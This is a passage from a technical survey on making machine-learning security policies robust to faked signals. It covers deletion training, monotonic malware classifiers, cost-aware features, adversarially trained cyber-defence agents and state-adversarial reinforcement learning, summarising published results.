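Another approach is to delete signals during training, so that the policy has to learn to decide without them. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, developed a worst-case version for classifiers that add up weighted features. For each training example, the method finds the *K* features that contribute most to the right answer and sets them to zero. The loss for that example is then

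max(0, 1 − y × score + s)

where *y* is 1 or −1 for the two classes and *s* is the combined contribution of the deleted features to the right answer. Training looks for weights that keep this loss small across all examples. The deleted features can differ from one example to the next, and they change as the weights change, so the classifier can't avoid the penalty by moving all its weight to another feature.

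The method, applied to policy A with *K* = 1, would delete the alerts on the compromised machine, which would lower the score to 0.08. Training would then increase the other weights until the policy could identify the machine without alerts.

In an artificial test, Globerson and Roweis gave classifiers 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test examples, a standard SVM made more errors, while their classifier's error rate stayed roughly constant. They also trained spam filters on 50 emails each. On a public collection, their filter beat the SVM even with nothing deleted. On emails from one researcher's mailbox, it beat the SVM until about 20 of the 185 words were missing. Beyond that point, both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class.

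The method needed a lot of computation for its time, and Globerson and Roweis left its extension to nonlinear classifiers as an open problem. Deleting signals at random is much easier because it works with any model, including a neural network. It also seemed to work better. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) trained classifiers for an average over random deletions, and they beat the worst-case method on handwritten digits with missing pixels. *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) reported the same advantage for its random method, especially when more than half the pixels were missing.

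These comparisons favour training with random deletions, because the tests also deleted pixels at random. An attacker would choose the signals that matter most. Training that deletes one of four signals at random removes policy A's alerts in a quarter of the examples, but with a hundred signals it would remove a given signal in only 1% of them, and a policy can do well on average while still depending on that signal.

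Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, tested classifiers against feature deletions chosen to do damage. Their method combined training against such deletions with a limit on the largest weight. In one experiment, they added two copies of the correct label to 20 ordinary features. A standard SVM made no errors when they removed one copy, which could have suggested that it didn't depend on either. When they removed both, its error rate rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, while their classifier's was 22%, near the best possible with the remaining features. However, they had specified in advance that the two copies were especially valuable, which a designer may not know about a real shortcut.

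### Masking in malware detectors and robots

A malware detector can also set a random selection of features to zero during both training and use, so that an attacker can't predict exactly which features will count. *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection* (2016) proposed this method and called it random feature nullification. Its results varied a good deal in the later comparison of malware defences that found little benefit from ensembles. Zeroing too many features makes the detector less accurate, but zeroing only a few will usually miss the ones an attacker has changed.

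Using zero as the masked value also matters, because masking has no effect on policy A's alerts if an attacker has already suppressed them to 0. If the attacker has raised them to 1, masking removes the false alerts, but only when the random selection includes them.

Robotics researchers have used masking to prepare robots for failed sensors. Their work offers an analogy to network attacks but no evidence about them. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues masked whole sensors while training a policy to drive in a racing simulator (*Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, 2017). They also trained it to behave similarly with different sets of sensors, so that the car would not jerk when one failed.

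In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) aimed the masking at the sense the robot relied on most. They estimated reliance from the network's attention to each input, and added a term to the training objective to spread that reliance more evenly. On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the standard policy succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts with normal vision, but in only 2 of 30 when the camera input cut out at random. The policy trained with targeted masking succeeded in 15 of 30 with the same interruptions. A policy trained with random masking, and without the added term, failed many tasks even with normal vision.

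For security, it is useful to mask the inputs a policy depends on in the groups that an attacker could change. A network defence agent might train with all of one machine's reports missing, since an intruder who controls that machine may control all of them. Shikada and colleagues blanked the camera input rather than showing the robot a false scene, so their result doesn't show that masking would protect against forged reports.

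### A missing signal is not a false one

A policy can pass every test that switches a sensor off and still fail when that sensor reports a false value. Suppose a policy uses policy A's score whenever the alert count arrives, and averages the other three signals when it doesn't. If the alert sensor on the compromised machine fails, the policy averages three readings of 0.8 and isolates the machine. If the intruder makes the sensor report 0 instead, the policy uses A's score, which is 0.08, and leaves the machine connected.

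Deletion training gives partial protection when it replaces a signal with a value an attacker would choose. In the four-signal example, zero means quiet, so training with alerts set to zero also prepares the policy for an intruder who suppresses them. It does not prepare the policy for provocation, because setting a signal to zero on a harmless machine only makes it look more harmless, and the policy never trains on a harmless machine with alerts at 1. Protecting against both would require training with each signal forced to either extreme.

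If the input marks which signals are missing, the policy may lose even its protection against suppression, because it can learn one rule for a missing reading and another for a zero.

Random errors are also a poor substitute for deliberate ones. Dekel and Shamir analysed features whose values were replaced with random noise averaging zero, and proved that a large enough extra margin makes a classifier almost as robust to this noise as to deletion. The extra margin grows only with the square root of the number of corrupted features, because random errors partly cancel out. An attacker who chooses the values can push all the errors in the same direction, so the margin has to grow in proportion to the number of corrupted features. Going from one corrupted feature to a hundred multiplies the extra margin by 10 if the errors are random, and by 100 if an attacker chooses them.

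### Remembering earlier readings

Memory can force an attacker to keep up a deception for longer. Suppose policy A uses the average of each signal's last four readings. If the compromised machine has one false alert reading of 0 and three real readings of 0.8, its score is 0.62, and the policy still isolates it. A second false reading lowers the score to 0.44, and the machine stays connected. With averaging, the intruder therefore needs two false readings instead of one.

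Averaging also slows the response to a real attack. If all the signals on a harmless machine jump from 0.1 to 0.8, the average doesn't pass the threshold until the third high reading. With a reading every five seconds, the intruder gains ten seconds. False readings stay in the average too, so a burst of fake alerts can still affect decisions after it ends.

A trained memory could do more than average past readings. It might learn that alerts rarely stop while suspicious file transfers from the same machine continue, and so give less weight to a sudden stop in alerts. Du and Kiekintveld's agent has such a memory, and its good results show that memory can help with ambiguous readings, but any protection against false readings is an inference.

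### Training against attackers that learn

Simulation can also expose agents to a wider range of attackers during training. In the earlier MiniCAGE results, training against two scripted attackers avoided the worst failures but gave up some performance against each. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained new attackers to find a defender's weaknesses, then retrained the defender against them.

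They gave the attacker in the second CAGE challenge two new abilities. It could flood machines with traffic, which can distract the defender. It could also break into a machine by a stealthy method that ordinary monitoring detects only 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the usual method. The attacker earned rewards for each stage of an intrusion, such as flooding three machines, moving into the next part of the network and reaching the critical server.

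The first defender tested had won the original competition. Neither scripted attacker ever disrupted its critical server, but a trained attacker did so in 66% of time steps without using either new ability. The defender had learned to stop two familiar attackers, and a different sequence of ordinary actions was enough to beat it.

KEEP, a stronger defender, resisted that attacker but not ones with the new abilities. Potteiger and colleagues then retrained it against a mixture of trained and scripted attackers:

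| New abilities | Server disrupted, before retraining | Server disrupted, after retraining | Defender's score, before | Defender's score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | −42.1 | −35.9 |
| Flooding | 43% | 0% | −392.4 | −21.3 |
| Stealthy break-in | 71% | 8% | −757.5 | −55.2 |
| Both | 63% | 0% | −894.1 | −39.7 |

The retrained defenders lost a little against the scripted attackers. Against B-line, for example, the score fell from −14.9 to between −17.8 and −24.9.

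An attacker with both abilities disrupted KEEP's server in 63% of steps when it was rewarded stage by stage, but in only 15% when it was trained with the challenge's original reward. A weak attacker can therefore make a defender look more robust than it is. The retrained defenders may also look too robust, because the table shows their results against the attackers they had practised on. A new attacker trained against a retrained defender might find another weakness.

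The stealthy break-in comes closest to spoofing. It makes an important signal much less informative, and the retrained defender handled that far better. But the sensors only failed to detect most break-ins. Nobody falsified an observation, and the attacker couldn't choose which break-ins the sensors missed. Potteiger and colleagues also didn't measure which signals the defender relied on before or after retraining.

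### Making sensors unreliable in simulation

Designers can weaken an agent's trust in a sensor directly by changing the sensor's reliability from one training episode to the next. The two detection rates above show how this would work. Suppose other evidence makes it equally likely that a machine is compromised or harmless, and that harmless machines set off a false alert 5% of the time. The table shows the chance that the machine is compromised if no alert appears:

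| Sensor's detection rate | Chance of compromise after no alert |
|---|---|
| Always 95% | 5% |
| Always 10% | 49% |
| 95% in half the episodes, 10% in the other half | 33% |

An agent trained only with a reliable sensor can treat silence as near-proof that a machine is safe, which an intruder can exploit by silencing the sensor. An agent trained with both reliable and unreliable sensors has to keep using the other evidence. However, it learns less from silence when the sensor is working well, so it will investigate or isolate more harmless machines. If the agent has memory, it may be able to estimate the sensor's reliability during an episode and recover some of the lost performance.

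This calculation supports random reliability as a way to reduce dependence on one signal, but its effect on spoofing is still an inference. Random failures are as likely on a quiet day as during an intrusion. An attacker would silence the sensor when it mattered, and might let it report accurately beforehand so that the agent learned to trust it. Simulated failures would resemble spoofing more closely if most happened during attacks and some produced false alerts on harmless machines.

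### What rewards can and can't change

An agent learns which outcomes to seek from its reward, so a poorly designed reward can produce bad decisions even when the agent's observations are accurate. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared dense rewards, which score many events and actions at every step, with sparse rewards, which respond only to a few outcomes. One sparse reward gave the agent a point whenever no machine was compromised. Another also took away a point when every machine was compromised. A dense reward took away a point for each compromised machine at every step.

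The researchers trained agents on networks of 2 to 50 machines in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, with 25 training runs for each setting. They judged all the agents by the number of machines compromised at the worst moment of each step, which doesn't depend on the reward used in training. On average, 2.0 machines were compromised with the sparse reward that gave and took away points, 6.3 with the dense reward, and 10.3 with a reward that only punished the loss of the whole network. Agents learn less from that last reward as they improve, because they rarely lose the whole network.

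The advantage was much smaller in MiniCAGE, a larger simulator. Agents trained there with a slightly adapted version of the sparse reward for keeping every machine safe allowed an average of 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 for agents trained with the standard dense reward. But in the worst 5% of cases, the sparsely rewarded agents allowed 3.11, compared with 2.02 for the densely rewarded ones. The sparsely rewarded agents also let the attacker disrupt the critical server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03, although they kept most intrusions to less important user machines.

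These agents also used the disruptive restore action more sparingly, even though their reward did not penalize it. This might limit the harm attackers can do by provoking unnecessary restores, since an agent that restores fewer machines has fewer chances to disrupt harmless ones. The main experiments did not test this because none used false readings. In Yawning Titan, the agents could see directly whether each machine was compromised.

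A better reward alone is also unlikely to stop an agent from depending on a single signal. If alerts are perfectly reliable in training, an agent that follows only those alerts would earn about as much under any of these rewards as one that checks all its signals.

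## When should a policy ignore or limit a signal that can be faked?

Extra signals protect a policy only if they are hard to fake. Suppose the designers of policy B, which has four equally weighted signals, add four more: the name, publisher, version and description that programs on a machine report about themselves. Each signal now has a weight of 0.125. The compromised machine looks safer because, by the earlier bound, an attacker has to fake at least three signals instead of two.

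But an intruder can rewrite all four descriptions in a minute. Setting them to 0 lowers the compromised machine's score from 0.80 to 0.40, so the policy leaves it connected even though the original four signals are accurate. An attacker who gets an odd-looking program onto the harmless machine can set the same four descriptions to 1, which raises its score from 0.10 to 0.55, and the policy isolates it. Neither change would have affected the original policy B. The bound depends on the number of signals, but an attacker cares about the effort needed to fake them, and each easily faked signal adds another way to change the policy's decision.

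A policy can drop signals that are easy to fake, but dropping signals without considering attackers can make the policy easier to evade, because an attacker then has fewer signals to fake. For example, a spam filter with a smaller vocabulary may catch ordinary spam just as well, but a spammer has to change fewer words to get past it.

### Choosing signals by simulated attack

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, put the attacker into the selection process. Ordinary feature selection looks for the set of features, θ, that makes the classifier most accurate. Their version maximises

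G(θ) + λS(θ)

where G is the accuracy without an attack and S is the average number of changes an attacker needs to get a malicious example past the classifier. The constant λ sets how much security counts. The procedure either starts with no features and adds the best one at each step, or starts with all of them and removes the least useful. At each step it trains a classifier on every candidate set and attacks it.

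This takes a lot of computing, since choosing 100 words out of 500 by adding one at a time means evaluating 45,050 candidate sets. Zhang and colleagues consider that acceptable because selection happens before the classifier goes into use. They tried using the evenness of a classifier's weights as a quicker measure of security, but it had almost no correlation with how hard the classifiers were to evade.

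The first test was on spam, using 500 words as features and a classifier that adds up word weights. The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words per email. Without an attack, the new method and ordinary feature selection performed about equally well. Under attack, the new method always caught significantly more spam, whether the spammer knew the classifier exactly or had only a substitute trained on 500 other emails. But even with only the substitute, a spammer who knew which words the filter used could still get past it almost every time by changing 20 of them.

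The second test used malicious PDF files, represented by counts of 114 keywords. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any, since removing an object can corrupt the file. The new method again did better on average, but results varied widely between runs. Most of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had only a substitute for the classifier, but few were when the attacker knew the classifier itself. Both tests changed feature values and did not produce working files.

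The PDF results also suggest that a designer could select features by the direction in which attackers can move them, which takes less work than simulating attacks. The method had mainly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files than in harmless ones. An attacker who can only add keywords can't lower those keyword counts, and so can't use them to make a file look less like malware.

### Signals that an attack can't do without

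Some signals are hard to fake because the attack depends on them. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop the malware from working. A PDF that attacks through a script, for example, needs an object that holds the script and others that connect it to the document. Tong and colleagues found only 8 conserved features among the 6,087 used by a detector called SL2013, 7 among the 961 used by its successor Hidost, and 4 among the 135 used by a version of a third detector, PDFRate.

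EvadeML attacks PDF malware detectors by repeatedly inserting, deleting and swapping objects in a malicious PDF. It runs the modified files on an isolated computer to check that they still do harm, so the files that evade detection are working malware. SL2013 withstood the attack for only 16 of 100 malicious files, and Hidost for 2. A classifier that used only SL2013's eight conserved features withstood it for all 100.

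That classifier was too inaccurate to use. With the threshold set to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware. A rule that flagged any file containing JavaScript did almost as well, missing 14% at the same false alarm rate. Malware can't avoid conserved features, but many of them are also common in harmless documents, so their presence doesn't show that a file is malicious. Standard statistical selection doesn't reliably find conserved features. Of the eight features it picked for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade.

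An attacker can also hide a conserved feature from the policy without removing it from the file. The PDF format allows a name such as "JavaScript" to be written as a series of character codes, which PDF readers decode but PDFRate's feature extractor did not. Tong and colleagues rewrote seven such names this way, and a classifier using only PDFRate's conserved features then missed every malicious file.

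Conserved features proved more useful as a limit on the simulated attacker. The researchers retrained each detector on manipulated examples, first letting the simulated attacker change any feature and then holding the conserved ones fixed. The table shows the share of malicious files for which EvadeML failed:

| Detector | Original | Retrained, all features changeable | Retrained, conserved features fixed |
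|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% |

The retrained detectors still used all their features, so they stayed far more accurate than the classifier that used only eight. PDFRate, retrained the same way, caught 98% of the files with disguised names. Holding the conserved features fixed seems to have prevented wasted training on attacks that are impossible in a working file.

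The choice of conserved features affects the results unpredictably. Fixing only the features that involve JavaScript, as an expert might, raised SL2013's figure to 100% but lowered Hidost's to 53%, which is worse than fixing none.

### Signals that count in one direction only

A monotonic classifier never lowers its suspicion when a signal goes up. If *x* and *x*′ are two sets of readings, and *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ′ for every signal *i*, then the scores must satisfy

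f(x) ≤ f(x′)

An attacker who can only add features therefore can't make a malicious file look safer.

Suppose a classifier checks files for three traits. It adds 2 points if the file uses a packer (a tool that hides a program's contents), adds 2 if it makes itself run at startup, and subtracts 3 if it contains text typical of harmless programs. It blocks files that score at least 3. The simplest monotonic version drops the negative weight:

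| File | Ordinary classifier | Monotonic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, packed, runs at startup | 4, block | 4, block |
| The same malware with harmless text added | 1, allow | 4, block |
| The same malware without the packer | 2, allow | 2, allow |
| Harmless program, packed, runs at startup, harmless text | 1, allow | 4, block |

The second row is the trick that defeated Cylance, and the monotonic classifier stops it. The third row shows that an attacker can still evade the classifier by removing a suspicious trait. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the classifier can no longer use good signs to clear a harmless program that has suspicious traits.

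Policies A and B are already monotonic, since none of their weights is negative. Raising a reading can never make either policy miss an intruder, but suppressing the alerts makes policy A miss one.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, applied the idea to about 1.1 million Windows programs. They went through 13 categories of features and asked whether an attacker could easily switch each feature on, off or both. They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept all or part of eight categories. They also redefined several features so that attackers could easily move them only towards "suspicious":

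| Evidence | How an attacker could manipulate the original features | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Packers | Switch to a different packer | Whether the program uses any packer |
| Libraries | Load a library while running instead of at the start | Whether the program loads the library at either time |
| Signatures | Sign with a newly made key | Whether a signature from each trusted publisher is absent |

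To imitate real use, Incer and colleagues trained classifiers on files scanned before a given date and tested them on files scanned just after it. Across five dates, an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.9%. The monotonic classifier caught 61.9% at a false alarm rate of 1.0%. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It includes the effects of both the monotonic rule and discarding about half of the 200,000 features, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

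Running both classifiers and blocking a file if either flagged it recovered most of the loss. One pair caught 73% of malware at about 1% false alarms. The monotonic classifier caught 56 percentage points of that, and an attacker limited to the easy changes could not hide that malware. The ordinary classifier caught the other 17 points, which an attacker could hide. Easily faked signals are still worth having because many attackers make no special effort to evade a given detector.

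The guarantee depends on the researchers' judgement of what attackers can easily do. They assumed that malware authors can't get a trusted publisher's signature, but criminals have since bought and stolen signing certificates. The researchers trusted a publisher only if they recognised it as reputable and it had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malware in the training data. A certificate in the name of an obscure business therefore wouldn't help an attacker, but one stolen from a trusted publisher would.

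Microsoft adopted the method in late 2018, and by 2019 it had three monotonic classifiers in its antivirus service. Like the one Incer and colleagues built, they catch less malware overall than ordinary classifiers, so Microsoft runs them alongside its other models. One of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. This is the best evidence that the method helps in practice, although Microsoft doesn't report the total number of blocks or the false alarm rate.

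How a system combines its classifiers also affects the guarantee. Blocking a file when either the ordinary or the monotonic classifier flags it preserves the guarantee, because fooling the ordinary classifier does not remove the monotonic one's flag. Microsoft uses another trained model to combine its models' outputs. Unless that model is also monotonic, a very low score from an ordinary classifier could in principle outweigh a high score from a monotonic one.

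### When the guarantee holds

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) states the conditions precisely for a given list of transformations available to the attacker. If the classifier is monotonic and no transformation on the list can lower any feature, then no sequence of them can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. This holds however large the changes are, which suits malware because a malicious program can double in size without anyone noticing.

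Both conditions are necessary for this proof, and their experiments show what happens without the first. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs, for up to a minute each. One set of features was EMBER, a standard collection of several thousand. The other was a set of 40 that they had picked because an attacker without the program's source code would struggle to lower them, such as the number of sections. The table gives each classifier's AUC, where 1.0 is perfect, and the share of programs for which every attack failed:

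| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | Attacks failed, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Attacks failed, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.946 | 98.5% | 0.962 | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 0.923 | 99.0% | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 0.762 | 100% | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Monotonic neural network | 0.690 | 100% | 0.874 | 71.5% |

On EMBER, the monotonic classifiers were no harder to evade than the others. Some EMBER features record proportions, which an attacker can lower just by adding bytes of other kinds. With the 40 chosen features, no attack evaded the monotonic classifiers, as the proof guarantees, but they ranked files much less accurately. The ordinary random forest lost little accuracy and resisted nearly every attack. However, no proof guarantees its robustness, and a one-minute automated attack is a weak test.

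Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse, that every detector robust to a list of transformations is equivalent to some processing of the features followed by a monotonic classifier. The theorem shows that a suitable set of features exists whenever a robust detector does, but it does not show how to find one, because the processing that satisfies the proof can be as trivial as computing the robust detector's own score.

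Their system ERDALT tries to learn such features from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotonic classifier can use the sum safely. ERDALT learns weighted sums that no known attack lowers and passes them to a monotonic neural network. With 1,033 attack examples, it reached an AUC of 0.930 and resisted 96% of attacks. A much simpler method did better on both measures. It discards every EMBER feature that any of the example attacks lowered and trains an ordinary random forest on the rest, which gave an AUC of 0.952 and no successful attacks. Neither method protects against a transformation missing from the examples.

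### The risk of provocation

The case for monotonic classifiers assumes that attackers want to avoid detection. Incer and colleagues argue that attackers have less reason to make harmless programs look malicious, which seems right for files. An attacker gains little from tampering with a harmless program if the only result is that antivirus software blocks the altered copy.

This assumption is weaker for a policy that isolates machines or locks accounts. An attacker can get a server isolated without controlling it, as in the earlier password-guessing example. A monotonic policy makes this easier in one respect, because reassuring evidence can't offset suspicious readings. In the three-trait example, if an attacker adds the packed trait to a harmless program that runs at startup and contains harmless text, the ordinary classifier's score rises from −1 to 1 and it still allows the program.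 The monotonic version's score rises from 2 to 4, and it blocks the program. None of the experiments on monotonic classifiers measured provocation.

### Weighting signals by what they cost to fake

A policy can weight each signal according to how hard it is to fake. Dropping a signal treats it as effortless to fake, while using it without restriction treats it as impossible to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) make this point about decisions such as lending in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, and observe that most behaviour lies between these extremes.

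*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* limits how much classifiers built from decision trees rely on features that an attacker can easily change. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and the rating sets how far the simulated attacker can move the feature in that direction. During training, the algorithm finds the examples an attacker could push across each candidate cut-off and assigns them to whichever side makes the split worse. It then picks the cut-off that still separates the classes best. In one illustration with six examples, the ordinary cut-off classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can move two of them across it. A safer cut-off misclassifies one example but leaves none within the attacker's reach, so it gets five of the six right with or without an attack.

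The researchers applied the method to 25 features of links posted on Twitter, to detect spam. Adding hashtags costs a spammer little. Spreading the final web pages over more servers costs a lot, because those servers have to belong to hosting companies that ignore complaints. The strongest available attack then searched for the cheapest way past each classifier:

| Simulated attacker in training | Accuracy | False alarms | Average cost of evasion |
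|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Moves any feature by 3% of its range | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Moves any feature by 10% of its range | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Limited by cost, first version | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Limited by cost, second version | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |

The first cost-based version made evasion 10.6 times as expensive as ordinary training did. Treating all features alike could make evasion more expensive still, but it then flagged 12% of harmless links. Knowledge of costs therefore improved the trade-off between robustness and false alarms but did not maximize robustness. Even the second cost-based version, which raised the fewest false alarms of the robust classifiers, raised nearly three times as many as the ordinary classifier.

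The researchers based the evasion costs on their own ratings and did not ask spammers what the changes would cost. On their scale, a cost of 0.106 is equivalent to moving one feature of the easiest kind to change by about 11% of its range. Under three other sets of weights, the first version's evasion cost was still at least seven times the ordinary classifier's, but all of those weights came from the same ranking of features.

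### Measuring the cost with real people

Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard different signals are to manipulate, in a setting outside security that offers a useful analogy. Some lenders in developing countries use people's phone habits to decide whom to lend to, and borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use and recruited 1,557 people in Kenya. They paid participants to change particular habits, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts, and used the size of their response to estimate how hard each habit was to change. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Simple averages were easier to shift than complex measures, such as how much call length varied.

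A version of their model with one signal shows how costs should affect weights. Suppose the score gives a habit a weight β, and changing the habit by an amount Δ costs the person ½*c*Δ². The person gains βΔ from the higher score, so the most profitable change is

Δ = β / c

and it raises the score by β²/*c*. Halving the weight halves the manipulation and cuts its effect on the score to a quarter. If everyone had the same cost *c*, everyone's score would rise equally and the lender could subtract the difference. Because costs vary between people, manipulation mixes up those who have the desired trait with those who find it easy to fake.

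The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if their phone use made the app classify them as, for example, high earners. When the researchers revealed the decision rule, standard methods lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, compared with about 8% for the method that accounted for how hard manipulation was. The paper has since been retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

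The comparison with intruders is limited because a phone user has to make every extra call, and each one takes more effort than the last. An attacker may write a tool once, use it thousands of times and sell it to others, and adding a megabyte of text to a file is no harder than adding a kilobyte. Intruders may also stand to gain far more than 1,000 shillings. But the experiment shows that defenders can estimate how hard a signal is to fake by paying people to try. A company could ask its own testers to fake each signal and record how long it takes them.

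In the model, a signal that people can manipulate can still be worth keeping if the people a policy should accept can produce it easily and the people it should reject can't. Code signatures are meant to work this way, since an honest publisher can pass an identity check and a criminal should struggle to. They become less useful as stolen identities get cheaper.

### If every signal is cheap

Cost-based methods need some signals that are hard to fake, and network traffic may offer few. *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (Schroeder de Witt, Huang and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who controls a botnet, a network of infected machines, and wants to hide the orders sent to it. The orders take up little bandwidth, and the attacker can use encryption, compression and freely available software to easily give this traffic almost any size and timing. If so, training a detector to withstand small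 changes may not protect it, because the attacker has no reason to keep the changes small.

One suggestion is that automated defenders might end up in what has been called "Whitelisting Hell". The defence would drop everything outside a few narrow ranges of permitted values, and keep changing those ranges, instead of looking for suspicious traffic. An attacker would have to predict the ranges and imitate the traffic inside them. The network would also lose flexibility, because new legitimate activity could fall outside the ranges.

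This is a hypothesis, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues did not build such a defence. The main difficulty may be keeping a whitelist up to date as ordinary traffic changes. In their data from a large annual cyber defence exercise, classifiers trained on one year's traffic raised noticeably more false alarms on another year's, and the researchers infer that ordinary traffic had changed as well as the attacks. An attacker could also exploit the whitelist to provoke a response against a harmless user by nudging that user's traffic outside the permitted range.

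### What a policy loses by ignoring signals

Keeping every feature but limiting its weight, as Sec-SVM does, works well if each change takes the attacker separate effort. If one action changes many features at once, leaving those features out is safer.

But discarding a signal also discards information, and the loss can look small on an overall measure yet still matter at the thresholds that security products use. The random forest lost only 0.016 of AUC with 40 features instead of EMBER's, whereas the monotonic classifier that Incer and colleagues built missed an extra 13% of all malware at a 1% false alarm rate. These figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different files and methods, but AUC can hide this kind of loss because it averages over many thresholds that no antivirus product would use.

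An average can also hide a complete failure to detect one kind of attack. Three of Roy and Minu's models, for example, stopped catching DNS beacons when they could use only traffic behaviour. An infected device may differ from a healthy one only in the addresses it contacts. An attacker can change those addresses, but a policy that ignores them also misses attackers who don't change them.

For this reason, it is usually better to limit what an easily faked signal can do than to remove it. In the pair of classifiers that Incer and colleagues combined, fragile features can help catch more malware, but they can't clear a file that the monotonic classifier has flagged.

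### A rule for choosing

The right restriction depends first on the cost of faking the signal in each direction, measured by making a real file, login or connection that still serves the attacker's purpose. In the table, a higher reading means more suspicion:

| Cost of faking the signal | Risk | How the policy should use it |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive to raise and to lower | Low | Let it count in both directions |
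| Cheap to raise, expensive to lower | Provocation | Make sure it can't reach the threshold without other signals |
| Cheap to lower, expensive to raise | Evasion | Make sure other signals can reach the threshold without it |
| Cheap to raise and to lower | Both | Apply both restrictions, or leave it out |

Failed logins belong in the second row because anyone can cause them. Contact with a known malicious server is closer to the third, since an intruder can easily switch servers but would usually find it harder to make someone else's clean machine contact one. A signal may have to move to another row as criminals develop new services that change how hard it is to manipulate.

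A policy should count signals that one action can fake as a single signal and limit their combined weight. The eight-signal policy went wrong by treating the descriptions as separate signals, each with a weight of only 0.125, which gave them a combined weight of 0.5.

Suppose the designers cut the combined weight of the four descriptions to 0.16 and divide the remaining 0.84 equally among the original signals. If an intruder sets all the descriptions to 0, the compromised machine still scores 0.67 and the policy isolates it. The quieter intruder's machine, which reads 0.6 on everything, scores 0.504 when its descriptions are set to 0, just enough for isolation. If an attacker sets the descriptions to 1 on the busy but harmless server, which reads 0.4 on everything, it scores 0.496 and stays connected. At a combined weight of 0.20, the policy would leave the quieter intruder's machine connected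 and isolate the harmless server.

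## What can adversarial training and robustness certificates guarantee?

For policies that are too complex to protect by limiting individual weights, designers can also use adversarial training and robustness certificates. Adversarial training, in which the policy is trained on inputs manipulated to make it fail, can make the policy harder to fool, but it proves nothing about attacks that were missing from the training. A robustness certificate proves that the policy withstands manipulation, but only within a stated limit.

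### An attacker who changes only what the policy sees

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added spoofing to the standard model of a learning agent. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process has six parts:

(S, A, B, R, p, γ)

S, A, R and γ are the states, actions, rewards and discount factor, as in the POMDP, and p gives the probability of each next state. B is new and lists the false states the attacker could report for each true state *s*. At each step the attacker picks a report ν(*s*) from B(*s*), and the policy chooses its action from that report. The system then transitions from the true state. For example, if an intruder hides the alerts on a compromised machine, the agent treats the machine as clean, but the intruder can still spread from it.

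A POMDP has fixed observation probabilities, so it can describe a faulty sensor that misses one break-in in ten whatever the policy is, but not an attacker who picks the report that most harms the particular policy in use.

Zhang and colleagues showed how to calculate a fixed policy's expected reward under the strongest attack. Finding the best policy under attack is harder. An agent that sees the true state never needs to act at random, but an agent under attack sometimes does. In their three-state example, the policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward once the attacker misreports the states, while a policy that ignores the reports and acts at random still gets some. They also proved that there may be no policy based only on the current observation that is best in every state, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another.

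They did find a limit on the damage:

largest loss ≤ α × D

D is the most that a permitted false report can shift the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward. But the total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so no loss can exceed 200 times the largest reward. The limit αD is therefore informative only if false reports shift the action probabilities by about one percentage point or less. An agent that isolates machines with many alerts and leaves quiet ones alone must shift its action probabilities by far more than that in response to some changes in the reports.

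The result is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues penalized agents for acting differently when given the true state and when given the worst permitted report of it. This made agents considerably more robust in video games and simulated control tasks, whereas simply adding attacked observations to the training data often made training unstable or helped little. The penalty suits meaningless noise better than spoofing. If the attacker can report a compromised machine as clean, a policy that acts the same way whether the report says "compromised" or "clean" is ignoring information it needs.

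### Why attacking is easier than defending

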